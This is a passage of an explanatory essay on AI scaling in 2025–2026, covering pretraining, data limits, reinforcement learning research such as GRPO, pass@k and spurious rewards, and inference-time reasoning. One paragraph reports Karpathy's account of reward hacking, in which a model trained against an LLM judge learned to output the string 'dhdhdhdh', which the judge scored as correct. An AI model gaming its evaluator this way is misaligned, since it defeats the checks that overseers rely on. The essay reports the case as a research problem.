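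OpenAI could have built a still better model by applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI says it lacked the time. In reinforcement learning the model has to generate every attempt, so each experiment on a large model is slower and more expensive. Developers also need many suitable tasks, which take time to write. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI doubts this mattered much, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then transferred much of its ability to a smaller one.

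The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments, probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI derived those figures from press reports of OpenAI's projections, so they are uncertain, but they suggest that OpenAI used more compute to develop models in 2025 even though the final training run used less.

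Other companies made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. The largest runs did not reliably produce the best models, so compute was evidently no longer enough to put a company ahead. Meta's enormous Llama 4 Behemoth, for instance, did not clearly outperform its rivals, though it might have done worse with less compute.

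If Epoch AI is right, GPT-5 is evidence that an extra dollar spent on post-training in 2025 improved models more than one spent on pretraining, partly because companies had spent so little on post-training before. A developer facing that choice would stop enlarging pretraining runs even if larger runs were still improving models exactly as the scaling law predicted.

### Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 a week before Sutskever's interview appeared. Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind who had worked with Sutskever on an influential 2014 paper, credited the model's improvement to better pretraining and post-training in a post reproduced by Kellogg (2025). Vinyals wrote that the team had achieved a drastic jump in pretraining, contrary to "the popular belief that scaling is over". He described the difference between Gemini 2.5 and 3 as "as big as we've ever seen" and said there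 were no walls in sight.

Vinyals was promoting his employer's new product, but competitors seem to have believed him. The Information reported that Google's success came from improvements in pretraining, where OpenAI had recently struggled, and that Altman had warned his staff to expect "rough vibes". Altman had reason to play down a rival's progress, so his warning is better evidence than Google's own publicity. Even Sutskever said in the interview that Google appeared to have found a way to get more out of pretraining, though he said he was relying on Twitter posts.

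Gemini 3 is less clear evidence for scaling. Vinyals said Google had improved pretraining, which could mean a larger model, better data, a better method or all three. Kellogg concluded that Gemini 3 was a much larger model. One piece of evidence in his thread is that Gemini 3 Pro was very accurate on a test of factual knowledge, and among models whose size is public, larger ones tend to be more accurate on that test. GPT-4.5's strong score on factual questions fits this pattern. But Google has not published Gemini 3 Pro's size or training compute, and better data could also raise its accuracy.

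Ord uses "scaling" to mean only adding more GPUs, and he counts methods that make pretraining more efficient separately. On that definition, he and Vinyals could both be right. Pretraining was bringing large gains again by November 2025, but nobody outside Google knows how much of those gains came from size.

### How much text is left

Sutskever's other reason for expecting the age of scaling to end was that the supply of data is limited. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. Live Science reported a projection that the data would probably run out by the end of the decade.

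Such dates come from a simple calculation. If parameters and tokens grow equally, a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text. According to a comment on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead*, DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens at the end of 2024, and so was Kimi K2, another Chinese model, in mid-2025. A stock of 300 trillion tokens is 20 times that, enough for 400 times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs would use all 300 trillion tokens in a little under four years, by late 2028. With only 100 trillion tokens the date would be 2027, and with 1,000 trillion it would be 2030, so a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by only about three years. The date also depends on how fast compute grows. At threefold growth a year, the 300 trillion tokens would last until about 2030.

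Developers can also use text more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times gave almost the same loss as training on fresh text. With more repetition, the benefit faded and eventually disappeared. Four passes over the available text would support another sixteenfold increase in compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that postpones the limit by less than two years.

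Progress would not stop suddenly if developers ran out of new text. The corrected scaling law gives a reducible loss of 0.069 for a model with 700 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens. A hundred times the compute would lower that to about 0.030 if the developer could find ten times the text. With no new text, putting all the extra compute into a larger model would still lower it to about 0.040, three quarters of the improvement. But that model would have 70 trillion parameters instead of 7 trillion, so generating each token would cost ten times as much. Limited data would also keep the loss above about 0.032, however large the model. The exact values mean little at this size, but the pattern is more trustworthy. When text is scarce, better models become much more expensive to run, which was already GPT-4.5's weakness.

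Pretraining data can include video as well as text. At a question session with Google's Gemini team at the NeurIPS conference in late 2025, one speaker didn't "quite buy" that data was running out, because Gemini had trained on only a portion of the available video, according to informal notes by gdymind. The notes don't cover how much a language model gains from more video, but they describe pretraining as close to a zero-sum game, in which adding one kind of data leaves less room for others.

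Developers can generate as much synthetic data, meaning text written by models, as they need, but its quality can be a problem. OpenAI used data from smaller models to help train GPT-4.5, mainly to make it better at following instructions and holding a conversation. Live Science warned that models trained on their own output may accumulate errors until they break down. The Gemini team had faced a mild version of this problem. According to gdymind's notes, the team spent a lot of time filtering out text from weaker models, which was spreading across the web and could harm training. The risk is smallest where a program can check what the model has written, as with code or a maths answer, and greater for subjects such as history, where no comparable check exists.

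Synthetic data also makes it harder to say how much compute a model took. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute that went into a large model that wrote its training text. A small final run can depend on a larger earlier one, which its published size would not show.

The remaining option is to learn more from each token. Lockwood, in *GPT-4.5*, quotes a prediction that researchers would now be "stacking data efficiency wins: 10% here, 20% there". Ten successive gains of 10% would make a fixed stock of text as useful as one 2.6 times the size, and ten of 20% would make it as useful as one about six times the size. Ord's comparison with the human mind suggests there is plenty of room for improvement. But these gains would require new methods, and to that extent Sutskever's argument about data is correct. Adding compute to the same recipe works less well as the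 text runs out, so developers have to change the recipe.

### Pretraining in the flagship models of 2026

OpenAI publicly returned to pretraining with GPT-5.5, released on 23 April 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, it was the company's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5. If that is accurate, OpenAI went fourteen months between new base models and improved GPT-5 and its successors mainly by other means. That would fit Epoch AI's account, in which OpenAI found a better use for its compute and later returned to pretraining.

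OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-5.5 "a new class of intelligence" in a briefing reported in Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), and said it needed fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 to reason through a problem. He was promoting the product, and he didn't separate the new base model's contribution from that of later training. GPT-5.5 responded as quickly as GPT-5.4, which could mean that it was not much larger or that it ran on faster chips.

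Prices are another hint about model size. OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5. That was twice the price of GPT-5.4 but far less than the price of GPT-4.5. Anthropic priced its Mythos model at $25 and $125, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.7. Outside analysts see such differences as a sign that companies are selling very large models again. They may be right, but a high price can also reflect a shortage of chips or a lack of competition.

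Mark Chen was still defending pretraining in June 2026, in Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), but his argument had shifted a little. At the launch of GPT-4.5, he had stressed that OpenAI could predict what more compute would bring. Now, in a clip that Latent Space posted, he said that OpenAI had "always found some kind of technique", either better engineering or a new research insight, to get past each barrier. He was defending pretraining as a field of research, a position much closer to Sutskever's than the two men's reputations would suggest.

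No official compute figures are public for GPT-5.5, Mythos or Gemini 3 Pro, so outsiders can't work out how much models now improve with each tenfold increase in compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training was growing too fast to stay a small part of the total and OpenAI was about to receive many more chips. It added that shortages of good pretraining text or RL tasks might get in the way. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the forecast remains unresolved because OpenAI has kept the training compute of its flagship models secret since GPT-4.

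## Does reinforcement learning teach models anything new?

Reinforcement learning (RL) brought quick gains in maths and programming in 2025, but researchers disagreed about whether it gave models new abilities or made them more reliable at things their base models could already do occasionally. If RL only improves reliability, pretraining limits what it can achieve, and more RL stops helping once a model consistently does what its base model could sometimes do.

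### How a scored attempt changes the model

Most open studies of the question trained models with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for R1. The model writes a group of attempts at one question, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. GRPO converts each reward r into a weight A by comparing it with the rest of the group:

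A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that every token in an attempt with a positive weight becomes slightly more probable where it appeared, and every token in an attempt with a negative weight becomes slightly less probable. The further the weight is from zero, the larger the change.

In *AGI is still a decade away*, in October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave Patel the example of a model that makes 100 attempts at a maths problem and gets three right. The mean reward is 0.03 and the standard deviation is about 0.17. Each right attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.03)/0.17, or about +5.7, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.03)/0.17, or about −0.18. The positive and negative weights each total about 17, so they balance. If half the attempts had succeeded, the weights would have been +1 and −1, so a rare success changes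 the model much more than a routine one.

If every attempt fails, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens mostly on problems just beyond the model's ability, where it most needs to learn. With 16 attempts per group, as for R1-Zero, a model that solves a problem 3% of the time would get at least one success in about 39% of groups. At a success rate of 0.1%, it would get one in fewer than 2% of groups.

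### Karpathy's criticism

Karpathy called RL "terrible" because it reinforces every token in a successful attempt equally. If the model tries two wrong approaches before it finds the answer, training encourages those steps as strongly as the ones that solved the problem. He described this as "sucking supervision through a straw", because after a long attempt the model learns only whether its answer was right. At a 3% success rate, that result carries about 0.2 bits of information on average, a fifth as much as a coin toss, for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens.

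The problem is mostly noise, as Karpathy said, and noise can average out. Suppose a useless detour appears in 10% of both right and wrong attempts. In most groups of 100, none of the three right attempts contains it, and training discourages it by about 1.7 in total. In about a quarter of groups, one right attempt contains it, and training encourages it by about 4. Over many groups these pushes cancel, and training ends up encouraging only steps that make success more likely, but this takes a great many attempts.

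*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar result for whole chains of reasoning. Although GRPO scores only the answer, it favours sound reasoning on average, as long as sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. For example, if a fifth of the attempts use sound reasoning, and 90% of those get the right answer compared with 10% of the rest, the sound attempts get an average weight of about +1.5 and the flawed ones about −0.4.

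The same team's training run also gave Karpathy some support. The model soon answered the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of its right answers still rested on flawed reasoning. GRPO can do little about that, because the weights it gives to answers are zero once every answer in a group is right. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, likewise concludes that rewarding answers alone does not ensure that the written reasoning can be checked or that the answer depends on it.

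One alternative to scoring only the final answer is to score every step of a solution. Karpathy said this is hard to automate, because a program can compare a final answer with the known one but can't easily grade half a solution. Laboratories therefore try using language models as judges, but the model being trained learns to produce bad solutions that the judges score highly. Karpathy recalled a run in which the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that was absent from the judge's training data and that it rated as certainly correct. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but Karpathy expected there would always be other nonsense that it scored highly. He thought training against such a judge might work for 10 or 20 training steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

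Even so, he thought earlier methods were much worse, because they only imitated people. RL doesn't need an expert solution to copy, and he said it can discover solutions a person might never come up with. He wanted to add other methods to RL, such as having a model review its own solution and work out which parts went well.

### Value functions and tasks that resemble benchmarks

Sutskever, in his interview with Patel a month later, described the same weakness and proposed a remedy, the value function, which is a learned estimate of how well an attempt is going before it has finished. A chess player who loses a piece can learn from the mistake without finishing the game. Likewise, a model that finds an approach to a proof hopeless after a thousand steps could learn at that point not to try it again. If the model is scored only at the end, it learns nothing until it has proposed a complete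 solution.

Patel objected that, according to DeepSeek's R1 paper, such estimates may be hard to learn because attempts can unfold in so many ways. Sutskever thought the objection showed a lack of faith in deep learning. But he said that anything a developer can do with a value function is also possible without one, "just more slowly", and didn't claim that value functions would give models new abilities.

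Value functions are an old idea. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to estimate value, and the newer GRPO saves memory and compute by leaving that network out. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On 821 competition problems that were not in the training set, the model got 10.2% right at the first attempt before reinforcement learning, 25.1% after GRPO and 26.8% after PPO. The value network made little difference here, but attempts were limited to 8,192 tokens, and Sutskever expects value functions to help most on tasks that take much longer.

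He also tried to explain why models do so well on tests and then make elementary mistakes at work. Pretraining uses nearly all available text, but developers have to choose the tasks for RL. He suspected that, perhaps without meaning to, they take inspiration from the benchmarks they want to do well on at release. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well will probably have the better career. His account of how companies choose tasks was based on what he had heard, and outsiders can't confirm it because companies seldom publish those tasks.

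### What happens when the base model gets more attempts

R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold during training. Because that score is an average over single attempts, it would have risen whether the model learned to solve new problems or only became more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes. To distinguish between these, researchers turned to pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

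A hypothetical test with two problems shows how pass@k can reverse a ranking. The base model solves each problem on 5% of attempts. After RL, the model solves one problem on 90% of attempts and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 5% and the RL model 45%. The base model takes the lead at 14 attempts per problem. With 256, it almost certainly solves both and scores nearly 100%, while the RL model cannot score above 50%.

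Most users would still prefer the RL model, because a right answer somewhere among 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which one it is. Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, is therefore a poor way to choose a product, though it is a good way to find out whether RL has taught a model anything new.

Yue and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, applied this test in April 2025 to models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, in maths, programming and questions about images. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up or overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its RL version with 128 attempts. The team also tested Qwen2.5-7B over the course of GRPO training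 on 2,000 competition problems, using both those problems and the 821 others.

| Training steps | Other problems, 1 attempt | Other problems, 256 attempts | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 42.5% | 64.3% |

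The model made nearly all its gains on problems it wasn't trained on in the first 150 steps, when its score at 256 attempts had barely changed. Over the next 300 steps it improved by 16 points on its training problems but only 3 on the others, and the range of problems it could solve shrank. At 128 problems a step, 450 steps is about 29 passes through the training set, so much of that shrinkage may come from training repeatedly on too few problems. Another RL algorithm in the study, Reinforce++, finished slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on all three problem sets. The evidence that RL failed to widen the range of solvable problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that RL narrowed it.

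The lists of solved problems are consistent with this. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the RL model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a set of programming problems, the RL model failed four that the base model had solved and solved one that the base model had not. A model trained by distillation, which means learning to imitate R1's written reasoning, did much better and stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that a teacher model can supply new ways of reasoning, but that current RL had not found any. They said that better exploration, more training, or tasks in which the model interacts with an environment might change this.

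*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, a later study from 2026, found much the same for ordinary RL in two Qwen2.5 models. With one attempt, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score across six benchmarks rose from 37.9% to 51.0%, and the 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 37.7% to 54.6%. With 64 attempts, the smaller model's average rose from 75.4% to 76.0%, and the larger model's stayed at 77.4%. After RL, both models also varied much less in the first calculation they tried.

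### Lucky guesses and longer training

Critics of these results first objected that a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by another language model. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its RL-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B. When only the answer had to be right, the base model caught up as before. When the reasoning also had to be right, the RL model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 attempts.

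This is a serious objection, especially since AIME 2025 came out after the base model's training data ended. The judge was a weak point because it was trained on R1's reasoning and may have been biased towards that style. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times, and they read some of the hardest cases themselves. RL's advantage was also much less clear on two easier benchmarks, which the base model could solve with sound reasoning within a few tries.

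Yue and colleagues had expected the objection. They removed 12 AIME problems that the model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, and found the same pattern in the remaining 18. They also read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution in five of the six clear cases. The two teams' findings are compatible, because a base model can produce a sound solution in hundreds of attempts even if most of its right answers come from bad reasoning.

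Programs are harder to get right by luck because they have to pass every test. Yue and colleagues still saw base models catch up with RL-trained models on programming problems. However, Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron, which found that the RL-trained model kept its lead on a newer set of these problems.

In another reply from NVIDIA, *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued that prolonged RL widens the range of problems a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team reported new patterns of reasoning and suspected that earlier experiments had trained in one field and stopped too soon, but acknowledged some loss in pass@k. The table above shows longer training doing harm, but that run repeatedly used one small set of maths problems, so it doesn't test the claim made by Liu's team.

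*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can build new abilities out of old ones by making a model better at small sub-tasks until it can chain them together. For example, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a fifty-step task about once in 70,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts would give it less than a 0.5% chance of success. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it succeeds about once in 13 attempts. The model could already do each step, but doing them more reliably lets it complete a task that was out of reach before.

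A language model gives at least some probability to almost any text, so the fact that the base model could in principle have written a solution proves little about whether reinforcement learning taught it anything new. It matters more whether anyone could find that solution in a realistic number of attempts, and on long tasks a modest gain in reliability can make that possible.

Cai and colleagues tried to get around the problem of groups in which every attempt fails. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem and picked 20 that it solved rarely or never. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to those 20, then ran GRPO on a wider selection of problems. They went through this cycle three times with each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points on average, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.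 RL evidently works well once a model has something to build on, but the new ideas came from the teacher, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

A change in the algorithm may help even without a teacher. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GRPO scored best at one attempt but fell below the base model at 512. A method that learned only from failures widened its lead over the base model at large numbers of attempts. One plausible reason is that lowering the probability of wrong attempts spreads that probability across all the other attempts, whereas rewarding a success concentrates it on that one solution.

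### Training with random rewards

Some of the apparent learning in these experiments doesn't depend on rewarding correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model, with GRPO using random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded.

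Random rewards should teach a model nothing, since good and bad steps get positive and negative weights equally often. Shao and colleagues attributed their effect to clipping, which limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, upward pushes on a token with a probability of 10% stop counting once it passes 12%, while downward pushes still count. A token at 90% would have to pass 108%, which is impossible, so clipping never blocks its upward pushes. Random rewards therefore tend to reinforce whatever the model was already likely to do.

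For this model, that meant working through maths problems by writing code, even though it couldn't run the code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers that used code rose from about 65% to more than 90%, and this model's answers were more often right when they used code. Llama and OLMo models, from Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, have different habits, and they gained little from the same training or got worse.

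Other researchers doubted that the gains were real. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticised several RL papers, including this one, for measuring gains from a starting score that was too low and that better prompting alone would have raised. For example, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later paper by the *Spurious Rewards* team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points with no training.

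The model may also have seen the test problems during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports in a review of the debate that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each one, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is too recent to have been in the training data, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that training with random rewards pushes the model towards retrieving memorised answers.

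But neither memorised tests nor a quirk of one company's models easily explains all the findings. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards raised the score of a version of OLMo-2 from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on maths questions it hadn't trained on. The training "questions" were strings of random tokens, preceded by an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning. Without the instruction, the result was very different. The paper reports the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

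Meaningless questions and scores probably can't teach a model mathematics. More likely, the model could already do it, and the training made it behave as the instruction asked. *Checking the Checkers* describes the exact cause as unsettled. To show that RL has taught a small model to reason, researchers need more than a higher one-attempt score. They need a fresh test and comparisons with a well-prompted base model and a run with random rewards.

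The random-reward results don't show that correct rewards are unnecessary. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) examined training that uses a model's own confidence as the reward. This strengthens the model's existing preferences, which helps as long as its confident answers are mostly right. When training continued, every version collapsed, whatever the settings. To keep improving, a model needs outside information, such as a checked answer.

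### A few decisions in each answer

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the places where RL changes a model's answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Then they had the base model write the answers, but replaced its token with the RL model's wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of tokens. This combination scored 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain.

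The RL model nearly always began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%, which was 35% of the gain. Most of the gain came from later choices, which were harder to copy. Prompting the model to check itself by inserting words such as "Wait" according to fixed rules did not have the same effect. The tokens borrowed from the RL model also nearly doubled the length of the answers, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning.

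The experiment counts against the simplest version of the view that RL only makes the base model's likely answers even more likely. Zhang and colleagues tried doing this directly, with a different sampling method. If the base model made one answer twice as likely as another, their method made it sixteen times as likely. This helped a little on MATH-500. On AIME it gave no consistent gain over ordinary sampling methods, and RL did far better. RL had changed the model's choices at certain points, often to something other than the base model's first choice.

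Even so, the base model wrote 96% of the tokens, so it could carry out most of the steps once it was on the right path. In one example, the base model missed an overlap between two families of solutions, and the RL model checked for it. A teacher would say that a student who starts making such checks has learned something, even if the student could always have made them when told to. RL does teach models something by that standard, but the evidence is much weaker by the standard of Yue and colleagues, who wanted to see models solve problems that were previously out of reach.

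The hybrid also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL model alone. It takes more computation to run because both models process every token, but it shows that decisions can improve without losing as much variety.

Evidence from inside the network suggests that RL teaches models something new. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features, or recurring patterns of activity, whose measured link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in RL and clearly positive by the end. The paper presents them as reasoning behaviour that RL built from scratch. But they may be older features that RL put to a new use, since a feature can score zero on that measure and still be present.

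### Does the skill carry over to other work?

Skills from RL do carry over to similar problems. After 150 training steps on competition problems, Yue's model rose from 34.5% to 74.4% on MATH-500, but the figure is hard to trust because Qwen models may have been trained on that benchmark. *LUMOS* (2026) found that an RL model with 7 billion parameters did better on unfamiliar school maths problems (74.3%) than on a familiar set (66.6%). The two sets may differ in difficulty, but a model that had only memorised its training problems would probably have done better on the familiar set.

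The benefit fades as tasks become less similar to those in training. DAPO-Qwen-32B showed no improvement on Minerva, even when Wen and colleagues graded the reasoning. They attribute this to its training, which used only maths problems with whole-number answers, whereas Minerva has many physics problems and allows answers in freer forms. In *LUMOS*, the gains from RL shrank on code generation. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that reasoning learned through RL helps much less with general questions than with checkable problems, and that models learn superficial shortcuts in some planning puzzles.

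OpenAI's published scores show a similar mismatch for o3-mini, which did twice as well as GPT-4o at fixing bugs but less than half as well on freelance programming jobs. This fits Sutskever's analogy of a student who practised for one kind of contest. But o3-mini is a small model, and a lack of general knowledge may have held it back on the freelance jobs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

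*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) proposes learning from expert examples in fields where answers can't be checked automatically. On the present evidence, developers would have to build good tasks and reliable scoring for each kind of work. If skills transferred well, they could train models on maths and also get better legal or business reasoning.

### How far small models can stand for frontier ones

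Most of this evidence comes from open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, because universities can't afford to train larger ones. One training run by Wen and colleagues took more than two weeks on 32 chips, or about 11,000 GPU hours. DeepSeek used about 13 times as many GPU hours to turn a far larger base model into R1, though on different chips. Commercial laboratories have since put much more compute into RL.

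It isn't even clear whether larger models would gain more or less from RL. *LUMOS* found that the advantage of RL narrowed substantially at 32 billion parameters, and suggests that in larger models RL mostly makes existing abilities easier to draw out. DeepSeek's experience was closer to the opposite. Wen and colleagues recount that the R1-Zero method worked poorly on a model with 32 billion parameters, which learned better from R1's written reasoning, but produced R1-Zero when applied to the much larger V3. A stronger base model occasionally solves harder problems, so RL has more successes to reinforce.

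Frontier training also includes tasks that these experiments left out. A model that edits a program, runs it and reads the error message gets information during the attempt that its pretraining couldn't have contained. Yue and colleagues suggested that the lack of such interaction might be one reason RL found nothing new in their tests. The leading companies don't usually release their base models, so outsiders can't test whether those models would match the RL-trained versions if given 256 attempts at the same tasks.

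Small-model studies therefore support Karpathy and Sutskever best on how RL works. It learns little from each attempt, depends heavily on pretraining, and transfers unevenly. The studies hardly test Karpathy's other claim, that RL can find solutions people would not, because their benchmarks consist of problems people have already solved. RL has found such solutions in Go, where programs taught themselves to play better than any human. Yue and colleagues note that those programs started from scratch and had far fewer moves to choose from than a language model has possible sentences. A language model needs pretraining to produce anything sensible, and they think this pretraining also keeps it close to what people have already written.

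## How much of the gain comes from letting models think longer?

A reasoning model has had extra training compared with its base model, and it writes much longer answers, which use more compute on every question. Ord tried to separate these two effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He attributed between 63% and 92% of the improvement on three benchmarks to the longer answers.

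### Ord's calculation

Ord needed test results for both a reasoning model and the model it was built from, which companies rarely make available. He used the pair of models that Anson Ho and Arden Berg had analysed two months earlier in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. The reasoning model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without "extended thinking". Ord assumed, as they had, that its base was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

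Ord plotted each model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, with tokens on a logarithmic scale. The reasoning model's scores at different thinking budgets lay close to a straight line, so each doubling of length added about the same number of percentage points. The base model scored slightly below that line, and Ord counted the vertical gap as the gain from RL at equal length. The rest of the gain came from longer answers.

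| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as the base model's. A 28-point gain from a thirtyfold increase in length is nearly 6 points per doubling, so the training alone improved the score about as much as letting the model write twice as many tokens.

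### How far the percentages can be trusted

Ord's guess about the base model could be wrong, but that would probably strengthen his conclusion. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from a better base model than he assumed, that model accounts for some of the gain at equal length, and RL accounts for less of it.

The straight line is a bigger problem. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the real curve has to flatten near those limits, and the base model started close to zero on the mock AIME. Ord found that the gain at equal length stayed much smaller than the gain from length with every S-shaped curve he fitted, but the exact figure of 92% depends on the straight line.

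He also tested only one pair of models, on maths and science questions, where long reasoning tends to help. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on a wider set of benchmarks and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of them. One was GeoBench, which tests how well a model can work out where a photo was taken.

The benefit of longer thinking can vary even within one task, depending on how clearly the request is written. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested a coding agent on five tasks at several levels of thinking effort. On one task, when the agent had only the original bug report, it succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. With ten better-structured descriptions of the same task, its success rate averaged 99.6%, and most of the extra thinking became unnecessary.

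A more basic difficulty is that the two causes work together, because RL taught the model to make good use of long answers. If the base model would have gained nothing from writing 30 times as much, a comparison at that length would show RL adding all 34 points on MATH level 5. Ord accepts that RL makes the extra length useful. His percentages measure how much of the gain requires longer answers, which is a fair basis for working out costs, but not how much of it would have happened without RL.

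Ord thought a comparison between generations of reasoning models would matter more. Ten times as much RL might improve scores at every answer length, or it might mainly let the model make use of longer answers. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because successive public models also differ in many other ways.

### Why Epoch AI found an even split

Ho and Berg looked at the same two Claude models and credited about half of the improvement to reasoning training and half to longer thinking. They measured the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more pretraining compute the older model would have needed to match the newer model's score. They estimated this by fitting an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores, then finding the compute at which the curve reached the newer model's score.

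For the Claude models, the central estimate was a gain of about ten times, with a range from one to a hundred. Ho and Berg then divided the gain with extended thinking by the gain without it. Because these gains multiply, splitting a tenfold gain evenly means that training and extended thinking were each worth a little over three times the compute.

Epoch AI attributed to training all of the gains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made with extended thinking switched off. But even in that mode, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often reasoning through a problem in its visible answer. Epoch AI noted this as a source of uncertainty, and Ord corrected for it by comparing the models at equal output length.

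This correction explains much of the disagreement. On Ord's line for MATH level 5, two to three times the length adds about 6 to 9 points. If those points count as training, training's share of the gain rises from 18% to between 34% and 44%. The different units may explain the rest of the disagreement. Ord's method is better for estimating running costs, since users pay for tokens in both the visible answer and the hidden reasoning.

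### A comparison across many models

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question with far more models in *The Price of Progress*. They calculated what it cost to run each model on a benchmark between April 2024 and November 2025, and measured how fast scores improved with and without holding that cost constant. They transformed the scores to account for the limits at 0% and 100%, and focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

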